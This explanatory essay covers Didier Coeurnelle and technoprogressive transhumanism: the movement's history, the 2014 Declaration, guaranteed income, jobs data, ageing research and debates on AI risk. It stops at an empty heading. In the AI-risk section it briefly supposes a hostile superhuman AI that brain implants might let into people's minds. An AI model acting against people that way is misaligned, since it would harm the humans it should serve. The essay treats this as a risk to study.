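# Didier Coeurnelle's technoprogressive view of AI, automation and social justice

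## Who is Didier Coeurnelle, and what is technoprogressivism?

Didier Coeurnelle is a Belgian campaigner for longer healthy lives and a Green politician from Brussels. He has long been vice-president of the Association française transhumaniste (AFT-Technoprog), the main transhumanist organisation in France. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to improve their health, lifespan and abilities beyond present human limits. Coeurnelle supports its left-leaning form, technoprogressivism. Technoprogressives hold that emancipation needs both technical progress and democracy. They want public regulation of artificial intelligence and other new technologies, and they want everyone to share in the gains from automation. They also want everyone to have access to enhancement, which is the use of medicine or technology to raise abilities or lifespan rather than to cure a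 disease.

### Offices and books

Most of Coeurnelle's positions are in organisations concerned with ageing. According to *Didier Coeurnelle*, a profile on the longevity site Lifespan.io, he is a founding member and co-chair of the Healthy Life Extension Society (Heales), a Belgian association. The International Longevity Alliance's *Board of Directors* describes Heales as the largest non-profit of its kind in continental Europe and also lists Coeurnelle as vice-president of AFT-Technoprog. *Affiliates*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), lists him as an affiliate. The IEET is an American think tank that publishes much technoprogressive writing.

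The sources only partly show which of these posts he still holds in 2026. The strongest evidence is the International Longevity Alliance's *ILA General Assembly 28 January 2026* (2026), which reports that members elected Coeurnelle to the alliance's board for two years as the representative of Heales, so he was still active for Heales at the start of the year. He is probably still co-chair of Heales and vice-president of AFT-Technoprog, but the profiles that give these titles are undated, so neither is confirmed for 2026. His role as a Green councillor in Molenbeek, a municipality of Brussels, is even less certain. The International Longevity Alliance's *Didier Coeurnelle (Belgium)* credits him with more than 20 years in environmental movements but lists no elected office, and the other two profiles do not mention one either.

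Coeurnelle wrote *Et si on arrêtait de vieillir!* ("What if we stopped ageing!"), on the prospects of a much longer life in good health, by himself. He wrote a second book, *Technoprog* (2016), with Marc Roux, the president of AFT-Technoprog. Its subtitle puts transhumanism "at the service of social progress". According to IEET's short notice of the book, *TECHNOPROG, le transhumanisme au service du progrès social* (2016), he and Roux retrace the history of transhumanism, including its controversies and excesses, survey techniques from connected implants to AI and robotics, and propose a technoprogressive approach to environmental, health and social problems.

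### From the Extropians to the technoprogressives

Transhumanism did not start out on the left. Roux, in a January 2017 talk (*Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre*, 2017), traced its modern form to a circle around the philosopher F. M. Esfandiary in California in the late 1970s and early 1980s. This first school called itself the Extropians. Its best-known members were Max More, who wrote its manifesto, and Natasha Vita-More. Roux describes the milieu as individualist and confident that science would solve any problem, with little interest in public health, the environment or social fairness. Its politics continue in libertarian transhumanism, which leaves enhancement to individual choice and the market and gives the state a small role.

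Roux gives a partisan account, and so does the American sociologist James Hughes, who made much the same complaint years earlier. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes called the movement's early politics a product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism" and argued that this made transhumanists unable to answer worries about equity and safety.

In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), later renamed Humanity+, which gave the critics a base. According to Roux, Hughes became its head in 2002. In 2004 Hughes published *Citizen Cyborg*, a book-length case for what he then called "democratic transhumanism". Bostrom and Hughes also founded IEET. Roux dates its founding to 1998 as well, but Hughes gives 2005, and his date is more trustworthy because he was a founder.

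The word "technoprogressive" came from outside the transhumanist movement. In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) identifies one prominent exponent of the term as Dale Carrico, a lecturer at Berkeley who emphatically does not consider himself a transhumanist. Carrico holds that technical development can be democratising and emancipatory, provided that legitimate, accountable authorities regulate it so that everyone with a stake shares the costs, risks and benefits. Hughes took up the word because it covered most of what he had meant by democratic transhumanism.

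Hughes also defines the term more precisely by placing it on three political axes. He argues that twentieth-century politics had an economic axis, covering taxes, welfare and regulation, and a cultural axis, covering civil liberties, religion and minority rights. Biotechnology adds a third, with transhumanists at one end and bioconservatives, who oppose enhancement in the name of human nature or dignity, at the other. Technoprogressives are progressive on all three. Libertarian transhumanists agree with them about culture and biotechnology but not economics. Under this scheme, a left-wing transhumanist can work with libertarians on some questions and with left-wing bioconservatives on others. Carrico sees no case for either alliance and rejects the scheme for that reason, denying that biopolitics is a separate axis. Coeurnelle's association, which keeps "transhumanist" in its name, is on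 Hughes's side of that disagreement.

Roux gives two reasons why a libertarian movement changed. The young Californians of the 1970s became powerful industrialists who could no longer say just anything, and others dropped the word "transhumanism" because it had become a liability. These reasons explain why people grew more cautious in public, but not why anyone came to care about equality. Roux also concedes that the technology giants, heirs to the libertarian strand, still build most of the technology.

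### How many transhumanists are technoprogressive?

Roux told his audience that in the years after 2002, internal surveys of the WTA's roughly 2,000 members found that more than 40 percent saw themselves as technoprogressive. Libertarians came second, with about 20 percent. He gave no year for either figure.

The survey results that Hughes posted to an Extropian mailing list support the libertarian share but not the other share. His message, *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006), lists the political labels that members chose in 2003 and 2005. His libertarian group made up 23 percent in 2003 and 22 percent in 2005, including "European liberals", who accounted for 7 points of the 2005 total. The left-leaning labels, from US-style liberal to communist, add up to 35 percent in 2003 and 38 percent in 2005. "Technoprogressive" was not an option. Hughes was defending the WTA against the charge of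 being socialist, so he had a motive to stress that the left fell short of 40 percent, but the message includes the full table, so readers can check his totals. Three years later, he used survey research for the opposite purpose and wrote that progressives outnumbered libertarians by two to one. The 2005 figures give a ratio of about 1.7 to one.

The label did appear in the WTA's third survey, in 2007, and 16 percent of respondents chose it. Another limit of that survey was that 90 percent of respondents were men, as Reynolds (2008) pointed out in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical post written the day after the survey's release. The membership was not especially European either. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, reports that about 45 percent of the more than 1,100 members who answered the early surveys lived in the United States.

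Figures above 40 percent do appear in polls of a different population, IEET's own audience. In 2013, 48 percent of more than 400 respondents called themselves technoprogressive. Respondents could pick several labels, and 14 percent of the technoprogressives also chose one from the libertarian right. Hughes (2017), in *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, reported a rise to 54 percent, though he gave the 2013 figure as 46 percent. He also extracted fourteen statements that work as a self-test, including that government should provide everyone with basic medical insurance and that people have a right to extend their capacities through technology. Nine in ten of the self-described technoprogressives agreed with at least ten of them. However, people who answer a technoprogressive think tank's questionnaire are more likely than most transhumanists to be technoprogressives. The safest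 reading is that by the mid-2000s the left as a whole outnumbered libertarians in the WTA, and that Roux applied a newer, narrower name to that broad group.

### The French association from the inside

In France, no large libertarian organisation came first. Roux recalls a small circle of cryonics supporters and a website, Les Mutants, which about ten anonymous contributors ran from 2002 to 2008. The lasting organisation grew out of an email list. *Malédiction des objets absents*, a doctoral thesis on the transhumanist movement (Dorthe, 2019), dates the list to November 2007 and the association's official founding to 8 February 2010. The founders were Roux, Stéphane Gounari, Alberto Masala and Florent Bergin. Coeurnelle was not a founder, but he spoke at the association's first public conference, in Paris in January 2011. The programme listed him as co-president of Heales, so he appeared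 publicly as an ally from the longevity movement.

Dorthe knew the association unusually well. He subscribed to its list in March 2010, paid his dues as member number ten, and from 2011 read the leaders' private correspondence and had a standing invitation to their monthly online meetings. He told Roux early on that he was neither a technophobe nor an activist. The drawback of this access is that he became a participant, and by 2018 he had sent some 600 messages to the leaders' lists. But it let him correct French critics, who tend to treat transhumanism as the ideology of distant companies and seldom look at the people who call themselves transhumanists. Those he met were hesitant activists, anxious to appear rational and respectable, who followed technical promises much more than they produced technology.

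The organisation he describes is small, with around twenty members in 2013 and just over a hundred in 2017. A leading group meets online once a month, usually on the first Sunday. Meetings start at half past eight in the evening and often run past midnight. Dorthe calls the style very democratic. The president and several others insist that everyone should have a say, so even choosing an email provider can take weeks. Within the group, the president, vice-president, treasurer and secretary handle the administration.

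The thesis describes Coeurnelle's work in the association only briefly. According to Dorthe, Roux, Coeurnelle and a computer scientist who goes by Alexandre Technoprog send the most messages on both the public list and the members' list, and are the association's most active leaders. Coeurnelle's vice-presidency was therefore more than honorary, and he had every opportunity to shape what the association published. But he did not necessarily write its texts. The website carries some articles under the association's name and others under a single member's, and in 2017 Alexandre and another member, Terence Ericson, contributed more than half of the content.

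Dorthe's notes also show that the group embraced its political label more explicitly over time. "Technoprog" was in the group's name from the beginning, but the 2014 statement of purpose he quotes mentions only spreading ideas about life-improving technologies and promoting their use. In 2017 the members rewrote it to affirm "technoprogressisme", which they defined as a transhumanism attentive to health, environmental and social risks.

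### The Declaration of November 2014

The text that people quote most often for the technoprogressive position came between those two versions. In November 2014 the association hosted TransVision, an international transhumanist conference, in Paris. Roux says the organisers deliberately asked the speakers what they proposed on the social question. They also invited opponents, and Twyman (2014) recalled in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF* that some of the views on the platform were openly anti-transhumanist.

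The declaration was drafted at a Friday-night meeting that Amon Twyman likened to a salon. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's reprint, *Technoprogressive Declaration*, dates the meeting to 21 November. Hughes (2014) published the text the next day in *Technoprogressive Declaration* and listed those present: members of AFT-Technoprog, Twyman for the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of the London Futurists, and Hughes for IEET.

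The drafters' core commitment is that "both technological progress and democracy are required" for humanity to keep freeing itself from its constraints. This distinguishes them from libertarian transhumanists, who can accept technological progress but regard democracy as a brake, and from left-wing opponents of enhancement, who take the opposite view. Hughes explained the link between the two in his talk at the conference. According to the abstract, IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), new technologies can emancipate people when democratic and transparent regulation makes them safe and effective and everyone can obtain them on fair terms. The rest of the page applies this to alliances with other movements, income and health care, and rights and catastrophic risks.

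IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015) lists Coeurnelle, spelled "Cournelle", among the individual signatories, with his titles at AFT-Technoprog and Heales. Roux also signed, and AFT-Technoprog signed as an organisation. It is unclear whether Coeurnelle helped write the text. Neither Hughes nor Twyman named the French members at the meeting, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that Coeurnelle, a vice-president, was there.

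Signing the Declaration does not prove agreement with every line. Natasha Vita-More, one of the original Extropian couple, signed as chair of Humanity+. Roux treats the Declaration's wide support as part of the movement's turn away from libertarianism, but that support may equally mean the wording was broad enough for people with quite different economic views to accept.

### Who said what

Coeurnelle's own views are clearest on ageing. He alone wrote *Et si on arrêtait de vieillir!*, and he publishes a newsletter for Heales called *The Death of Death*. He wrote *Technoprog* with Marc Roux, and its argument belongs to both of them unless a passage says otherwise. *Marc Roux*, a biographical note from the Paris music-research institute IRCAM, lists the book as Roux's without mentioning a co-author. The Declaration is a joint text of several organisations, and Coeurnelle endorsed it by name.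 The statutes and the unsigned articles represent the position of AFT-Technoprog. Roux's 2017 talk presents his own views, though he often describes what "technoprogressives" in general believe.

Coeurnelle can't be assumed to share Roux's scepticism about immortality, even though the two are close colleagues. In his talk, Roux said that many members of the association reject any claim to a final victory over death, and that "the death of death" can only be a slogan, though an effective one for attracting the media. Coeurnelle's newsletter has that title, and the Lifespan.io profile lists him as a lifelong member of the Immortality Institute. He may well use the phrase to attract attention, as Roux says others do.

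## How should the gains from automation and enhancement be shared?

The Technoprogressive Declaration calls for everyone to have an income, healthcare and education whether or not they have a job, and for everyone to have access to treatments against ageing. Coeurnelle signed it, but his own talks and interviews are mostly about ageing. Cyril Gazengel, a software engineer in banking and another member of AFT-Technoprog, makes the fuller argument about work.

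### Work and income

In the text that Hughes published, the argument about work runs roughly as follows:

1. AI, robotics and other technologies increasingly destroy more jobs than they create.
2. Older people live longer, so they need an income for more years.
3. An economy in which people live on wages, or on pensions that wages pay for, will therefore fail to support everyone.
4. In any case, nobody should have to toil in order to live.
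5. Every human being should therefore have a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong access to education.

The signatories don't state the point about wages and pensions, but job losses and longer lives would require a "radical reform of the economic system" only if that point is true.

Gazengel (2014) explains in *The Labor Transition* why this wave of automation might differ from earlier ones. When machines replaced farm workers, they moved into factories, and Western factory workers later moved into services for the same reason. Software can now do service work too, such as diagnosing patients or trading shares, and there is no obvious next sector for workers to move into. Gazengel therefore considers a universal income, which is a guaranteed income paid to every citizen without conditions. He also hopes that free online courses will let people without money or a good university nearby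 learn complex skills.

Education and a universal income suit different futures. Gazengel expects education to keep displaced workers moving into new occupations, as they did in the past. If he is right, work will not end, and a universal income would mainly support people between jobs. It becomes indispensable only if the new occupations fail to appear. In response to the objection that people would stop working, he says that experiments in the United States and Canada found only a small effect, which would matter even less if machines did the work. He also mentions the objections that the payment would cause inflation and that no state could fund it, but leaves other advocates to answer them.

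The moral claim that people should be free from the necessity of toil does not depend on a forecast of job losses. Even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, someone who takes a miserable job to avoid destitution is not free in the signatories' sense, and a guaranteed income would let them refuse it. In The Progressive Post's *We need to restructure the distribution of income*, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs doubts that technology is ending jobs but still defends a universal income. He expects the earning power of people with capital, intellectual property or especially lucrative skills to explode, and he argues that benefits aimed only at the poor trap people in unemployment. Conversely, someone could accept that jobs will disappear and still prefer a shorter working week or public employment to a guaranteed income.

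The usual objection to the moral claim is that it rewards laziness. In *Surfer plutôt que travailler ?*, Vanderborght answers it with a liberal-egalitarian defence of an income without a duty to work. Liberal egalitarians generally hold that the state should share resources fairly and let people decide how much leisure to take. Their argument is more convincing for wealth that nobody alive created, such as natural resources and inherited technology, than for what other people produce by working today. Automation therefore strengthens the argument, because machines produce a larger share of total wealth.

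Some critics doubt that transhumanists want to free anyone from work. *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail* (2023) presents transhumanism as a new tool of capitalist exploitation. Gazengel is open to this criticism when he suggests enhancing people so they can keep up with machines. The Declaration is less open to it, because a person with a secure income can turn down an employer who wants enhanced staff.

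### The evidence on jobs in 2026

Almost four years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the clearest sign of harm in the economic data concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a paper in August 2026 whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Brynjolfsson also co-wrote *Race Against the Machine*, one of the books Gazengel relied on in 2014. The three found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This figure measures a gap between groups rather than the number of jobs lost, so it would widen if young people moved from exposed occupations into others, even if as many of them had work as before.

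In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true because hiring fewer beginners takes a long time to shrink a firm's total staff noticeably. Even the effect on hiring is doubtful in Canada, where Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a Head Topics report of November 2026. Youth hiring fell there too, but it also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, perhaps a weak economy, explains much of the decline.

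Employers in some countries may now be slower to hire beginners for work that AI can do. This is a much smaller effect than the net loss of jobs that the signatories said in 2014 was already under way.

These studies can tell us little about the long run. They compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones, so they miss any effect that reaches both groups. If AI made firms richer and they hired more people of every kind, or if it reduced spending everywhere, the gap between the groups might not change. The studies also cover only four years, and AI systems were far weaker at the start of that period than they are today. For the same reasons, the figures don't prove the sceptics right. One sceptic, the sociologist Juan Sebastian Carbonell, argues in an interview with Berthier, *Les IA déplacent le travail mais ne remplacent pas des emplois*, that machines never completely replace workers,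 but nobody can establish that from the record so far. It is therefore safer to base the case for a guaranteed income on the moral claim and treat the forecast as an extra reason to prepare.

### Ageing research as a public task

The signatories call for "dramatically expanded governmental research into anti-aging therapies", universal access to the results and faster approval of drugs and medical devices. In a January 2016 interview with IEET, Coeurnelle said that therapies for everybody would be socially and economically useful, so public institutions should make research against ageing a priority.

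He gave more detail in the slides for an October 2018 talk in Madrid, Heales' *How to favor clinical trials for longevity* (2018). He thought a treatment against ageing was "very probably" possible within 15 to 30 years and proposed a European or worldwide project modelled on the Manhattan Project or the moon landing. It would centre on double-blind trials in which one group gets the best available treatment and the other gets the same treatment plus the new therapy. His first candidates included aspirin and the diabetes drug metformin, with gene therapy to follow.

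In the slides, he also wished for no patents at all, or at least none on anything paid for with public money. This fits his call for public funding, because a company that can't patent a treatment has little reason to spend the €1 billion he estimates it costs to test a new drug in Europe. The public would therefore have to pay for the trials, and could then let any manufacturer make the drug.

Coeurnelle blames most of that €1 billion on heavy regulation. His co-author Roux told his 2017 audience that new products should go through many more risk studies before sale than they do now. The two positions are compatible if the savings come from cutting paperwork rather than safety tests, but the Declaration's clause on faster approval does not specify which requirements should be dropped.

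Coeurnelle expects universal access to be affordable because a therapy can be cheap even when its development is expensive. He compares such therapies to smartphones and points out that metformin costs a few cents a dose. But he considers gene therapy the most promising approach in the longer term, and gene therapies have so far been among the most expensive treatments in medicine.

### Therapy, enhancement and health insurance

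The Declaration's most radical claim about health is that there is "no distinction" between therapies and enhancement. Treating ageing is hard to classify as either, because decline in old age is normal but leads to most serious disease.

Dropping the distinction would change how public health insurers decide whether to pay for a drug such as metformin. Suppose two 70-year-olds request it, one to treat type 2 diabetes and the other, who is healthy, to age more slowly. An insurer that keeps the distinction pays only for the diabetic, because the other applicant has no disease to treat. Without the distinction, the insurer can't refuse someone just for lacking a diagnosis, and has to judge both requests by how much health the drug adds, how good the evidence is and what it costs.

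At five cents a dose and two doses a day, a year's supply of metformin costs less than €40, so the obstacle would be a lack of evidence rather than cost. When Coeurnelle described metformin in 2016 as the most promising near-term treatment, researchers had not yet carried out the planned American trial on 3,000 mostly healthy older people. Without results of that kind, an insurer can't tell what a healthy applicant would gain. For a gene therapy, cost could well be the obstacle. At a hypothetical €100,000 per person, treating a million healthy people would cost €100 billion.

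Taken literally, the Declaration covers more than ageing. If everyone has a right to healthcare, and healthcare includes enhancement, then a drug that sharpens a healthy person's memory has the same claim on public money as insulin. No insurer could pay for everything. It would have to rank treatments, probably by how badly off people are without them, and that would bring back much of the old distinction between therapy and enhancement.

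Coeurnelle's own remarks suggest a more modest route. In 2016 he noted that ageing was missing from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and that the campaigner Daria Khaltourina was trying to change this. In 2018 he welcomed the classification's eleventh revision because it covered diseases of old age better. If ageing counts as a disease, the distinction can stay, and treatments for ageing are among those that insurers already cover.

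He also expected patients to press for senolytics, drugs that clear away the senescent cells that build up with age. In an interview carried by Fight Aging!'s *Didier Coeurnelle on Advocacy and the Transition Years for Rejuvenation Therapies* (2018), he suggested that even if these drugs had only a moderate effect, people outside the longevity movement would start asking for them, and in some countries perhaps for social security to reimburse them.

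The most practical version is in a 2026 paper that Coeurnelle signed with about eighty co-authors. In *The need to increase support for healthy ageing and longevity research*, Stambler, Tietz-Latza and colleagues propose an EU programme on healthy ageing. Among other things, they want longevity treatments to go through Europe's existing health technology assessment, in which public bodies examine what a new treatment adds to those already in use. They ask for robust evidence and equity, and their proposal does not depend on abolishing the distinction between therapy and enhancement.

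### Coeurnelle's case for longer lives

Coeurnelle is a jurist who specialises in social security and works in a Belgian federal public service, and part of his case is legal. The summary of his talk in IEET's *Collective consequences of a very long life* (2014) raises the question of whether the state should subsidise life extension, and suggests that medical progress changes how to understand the right to health defined in constitutions and treaties. His Madrid slides end with "more equality and equity" and a "duty to rescue". He probably means that if 110,000 people a day die of ageing, as he estimates, a state that could help them and does not is like a bystander who ignores someone in danger. The comparison is imperfect, because a bystander's duty covers help that is already available, whereas research may fail.

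His figures also support sharing treatments worldwide. He attributes 90 percent of deaths in Spain to ageing, 70 percent globally and 50 percent in the poorest countries, so therapies that reached only Europe would leave out most of the people who need them. But if half of deaths in the poorest countries have other causes, many of them cheap to prevent, governments there could reasonably deal with those first.

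Coeurnelle wants people to live much longer in good health, but he does not promise immortality. Gomet, a Marseille news site, reports that he answered no when a young man at a conference asked him whether people could become immortal. He thinks longer, healthier lives would also be good for the environment. In a personal statement he writes that "sustainable bodies" would give people more time to help each other and look after the planet. He also took this message to environmentalists. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Ecologisme et transhumanisme*, a hostile account, records his invitation to Primevère, France's largest ecological fair, in 2016.

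This ecological argument is the weakest part of his case. People who live longer have more time to protect the environment, but they also consume for longer. *El movimiento transhumanista antienvejecimiento* (Espinoza Venzor, 2025) even links the anti-ageing movement to ecocide. A better argument might be that people who expect to be alive in 2150 have a personal stake in that year's climate, but even that shows only a motive, and many people already act against their long-term interests.

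The economic argument is stronger, although it conflicts with the Declaration's forecast about jobs. Stambler and colleagues cite projections that by 2050 about 30 percent of Europeans will be 65 or older, with almost 57 people of that age for every 100 of working age. They argue that healthier older people would stay productive for longer and need less care. Roux likewise hopes that repeated cycles of training and activity will replace the single sequence of school, job and retirement, so that people who fail once can start again. Both hopes depend on long-lived people having something to do, and the economic savings depend on paid work in particular. If machines take most of the jobs, better health still lowers medical bills but adds few years of wages and taxes, so longer lives would have to be funded another way.

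### Amounts, funding and ownership

The Declaration contains no amount for the guaranteed income and no tax to fund it. Gazengel proposes neither, and IEET's notice of *Technoprog* mentions an approach to social problems but no figures. Coeurnelle discusses research funding in his interviews and slides. He looks to European and American public money and to private backers such as Google's Calico and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, but does not name a total budget.

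The missing amount matters because it largely decides what kind of policy this is. The Declaration's wording allows either a universal payment or one that only tops up low incomes. A universal payment equal to a quarter of GDP per head costs a quarter of GDP, before any savings on the benefits it replaces. A top-up costs much less, but people lose it as they earn more, which is the trap Van Parijs wants to avoid.

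The signatories also leave open who should own the machines. Saint-Paul (2017), in *Robots*, examines different scenarios for who owns the robots and how their output reaches everyone else. Gazengel hopes that 3D printing and crowdfunding will let individuals produce without a factory or a bank, which would spread ownership of small-scale production but not of the large AI systems that worry him. Coeurnelle's position on patents concerns the ownership of medical knowledge. A similar rule for publicly funded AI would be a natural extension, but he does not propose one in the slides.

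Coeurnelle also gives no rule for who would get treatments first while they are scarce. His closest guidance concerns trial volunteers, who should be in good health and old enough, with example ages running from 70 to 95 for men and 99 for women. In 2016 he added that people close to death who give informed consent to an experimental treatment are probably luckier than those who get only classical drugs. Under his plan, the very old would therefore be among the first to try new therapies and bear the risk. But he chose them as test subjects, so his plan doesn't settle how a health service with too few doses should choose between a 95-year-old and a 60-year-old.

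## How should AI be governed, and how dangerous is it?

Coeurnelle wants researchers to use AI against ageing, and he thinks some fears about AI are mistaken. His known remarks on the subject are few. Neither his 2016 interview with IEET nor the published summary of a talk he gave in Dublin in 2024 mentions the danger that AI could escape human control. The evidence about his view of that danger comes from the Declaration he signed and from other people in AFT-Technoprog.

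### Coeurnelle on AI as a research tool

In the interview, Coeurnelle told IEET that without AI or huge investments, people might have to wait many more years for a breakthrough against ageing. This was partly because European and American rules that protect patients and laboratory animals make it hard to test treatments quickly on living beings. He wanted researchers to do as many experiments as possible in a computer or in vitro first, so he thought longevity campaigners should aim both to use AI and to improve it.

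Recent research partly supports his view. In *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles*, Ying, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues (2025) used AI to look for promising treatments, and one drug they found this way improved signs of frailty in mice. AI can thus speed up the choice of what to test. But a trial of whether a drug delays disease in 70-year-olds still takes years, and such trials are central to Coeurnelle's plan.

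By 2024 he was more concerned with the data that AI needs. According to Live Forever Club's *Personal Autonomy in Sharing Health Data*, he argued that private companies hold much health data that scientists should be able to use for public benefit. He pointed to the European Health Data Space, then a forthcoming EU law to connect health databases across Europe for research, but warned that bureaucracy could delay it until 2030. He wanted data sharing to be public and non-profit, which he thought would earn more trust and give people less reason to steal data. The claim about trust is plausible, but the claim about theft is less so, because a stolen medical record is worth much the same whoever held it.

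Coeurnelle also said that fears about AI and privacy are often misplaced, because AI can process the data without human intervention. This addresses the worry that a curious employee will read someone's file, but an insurer or employer could still act on what an AI system infers from the file without anyone opening it.

He may have said more about the larger dangers elsewhere, such as in his monthly newsletter or in a filmed interview titled *Didier Coeurnelle – Life Extension and Existential Risks*, though the interview's description mentions only his projects and his advice to other campaigners.

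### What the Declaration asks for

The signatories of the Declaration call the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and expect new technologies to make it dramatically better or worse. In the text that Hughes published, AI appears by name only in the passage on jobs. The demands about governance cover emerging technologies in general, so it is safe to infer that they apply to AI.

The first demand is that technologies be "well-regulated and made universally accessible in strong and just societies". The signatories also want to work with movements that try to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They intend to teach these movements about new threats and propose technologies that could help. They say transnational cooperation can address man-made and natural threats, but propose no treaty or international agency.

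Regulation and universal access can conflict. If anyone could download an AI system capable of designing a pathogen, wider access would increase the danger. The two demands are compatible if everyone receives the benefits, such as a diagnosis or a cheap medicine, while a public authority decides who may run the most dangerous systems. The signatories don't distinguish between access to the benefits and access to the systems.

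### Democratic control in practice

Democratic control of AI could mean legislation, public funding or deliberation among citizens. The Declaration only partly covers the first two. Its signatories want regulation but don't say who should write or enforce it, and the government research they request is into ageing. They don't describe how citizens would deliberate.

Legislation, public funding and public deliberation serve different purposes. A parliament can forbid a company to release a model before outsiders have tested it. Public money can pay for work that companies neglect, such as the non-profit data systems Coeurnelle wants, but it can't stop a company from training a dangerous model. Deliberation can show how much risk people would accept in return for faster cures, but companies can ignore the result unless a parliament acts on it.

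The association's Strasbourg branch has tried deliberation on a small scale. AFT-Technoprog's *Débat citoyen* (2026) invited the public to a two-hour discussion in a restaurant on 20 June. Participants needed no technical knowledge and could propose subjects to discuss in small groups. Suggested subjects included AI in medicine and the effects of automation. The organisers borrowed their method, "Parlons-en" ("Let's talk about it"), from a group that grew out of the Yellow Vest protests. They announced no plan to take the results to a legislature, so the event was closer to civic education than to control of AI. The branch also declared itself for democracy and against "globalists", which is hard to reconcile with the Declaration's hopes for transnational cooperation.

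### Five attitudes to AI risk

AFT-Technoprog's website is also the original home of *Transhumanism and AI*, a much fuller discussion of the danger. Its author wrote it some time after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and reposted it on two English-language forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. As with other members' articles, neither the association nor Coeurnelle is bound by it. The author finds no consensus among transhumanists and their allies, and describes five attitudes:

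- AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and will bring great benefits. The example is Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of artificial general intelligence and president of Humanity+.
- The risk is high but worth taking. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes for a century of discoveries in a decade and would rather build superhuman AI himself than leave it to less ethical companies.
- It is natural for more intelligent machines to succeed humanity. Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for favouring humans.
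- Technology should advance as fast as possible. This is the view of the "effective accelerationists", whose most influential figure is the investor Marc Andreessen.
- Developers should slow down or stop. The author puts Nick Bostrom here, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading figure in AI safety.

The author is plainly closest to the last group. The article argues that transhumanists did much to start AI safety research, and that nobody calls civil engineers "anti-bridge" for making sure bridges stay up. The author objects to the idea of machines succeeding humans because machines may never be conscious. Bostrom calls such a world a "Disneyland without children", full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

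The classification is imprecise in places. Bostrom wrote an early paper on existential risk in 2002, but studying a risk is different from calling for a halt. The author attributes low estimates of the risk to unfamiliarity with AI safety research or outright rejection of it. This doesn't address people like Goertzel, who knows AI well and may have reasons for rejecting the safety researchers' conclusions.

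Amodei no longer fits neatly into the second group either. He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed giving governments the power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

The article gives two probabilities of extinction, and neither is reliable enough to base an argument on. One is an average estimate of 30 percent among AI safety researchers. The author doesn't name the survey, and people who think the risk is high are more likely to choose that career, so the average is probably higher than it would be among AI researchers in general. The other is a 25 percent chance of extinction within five years, which the author attributes to Amodei. The five-year limit is doubtful, and Amodei's best-known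 estimate covered more than extinction. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, which includes disasters that people would survive.

In September 2026, French commentators debated another figure in Atlantico's *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026). All such numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past cases to count.

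### Should people enhance themselves to keep up with AI?

*Transhumanism and AI* rejects three versions of the idea that human enhancement is the answer to AI, which may be surprising from a transhumanist. It does so partly because AI will probably surpass people before enhancement is ready.

The first version is about jobs. Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and essayist, wants people to raise their abilities to stay competitive at work. Coeurnelle thinks they would lose anyway, because AI doesn't sleep, thinks fifty times faster than people and can duplicate itself instantly. He also thinks winning would be undesirable. When tractors arrived, society reorganised so that farm workers no longer had to spend fourteen hours a day in the fields, rather than giving them giant wheels to compete. Gazengel was more favourable to enhancement for work in 2014, so the association's members don't all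 agree.

The author's best point is that AI systems can be duplicated. If a drug doubled a programmer's output, an employer could get the same gain by running one more copy of an AI system, probably for less than a second salary. Enhancement would therefore not protect workers in general, though it might still help in jobs where customers want a human being, or where a person and an AI system each do something the other can't.

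Musk proposes that people merge with AI. His company Neuralink develops brain implants, which he hopes will keep people from becoming obsolete. The author replies that the implants will come too late, and that they could not protect anyone from a hostile superhuman AI and might give it a way into the brain. The second reply is stronger because it would hold even if everyone had an implant tomorrow. A faster connection to a computer gives people more information, but it doesn't let them control what the computer does.

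The author also thinks that Alexandre and Musk would leave people little choice about enhancement. If a job or basic security depended on it, those who refused would be marginalized. Technoprogressives, however, want everyone to be free to decline.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants people of greater intelligence to work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what people intend and value), because he fears that the problem is too hard for people as they are. The author again objects that AI will overtake humanity long before a genetically enhanced generation grows up. Yudkowsky has raised the idea of using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on adults, which would be quicker, but he admits that it is unlikely to work.

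The timing argument is sound if AI development continues at anything like its present speed. A child born from an embryo edited in 2027 would reach 25 in the early 2050s, and AI systems already outperform specialists at a growing range of intellectual tasks. But Yudkowsky also wants to stop AI development, as the author acknowledges in classifying his position, and a halt would provide the missing time. The objection to his plan should therefore be that governments could not keep up a halt for 25 years. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would make no difference to his plan.

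The author concludes that people should design AI that shares their values instead of trying to compete with it. This is sensible, but if AI may surpass people within a few years, alignment researchers have only those years to succeed.

### The calls of 2025 and 2026 to slow AI

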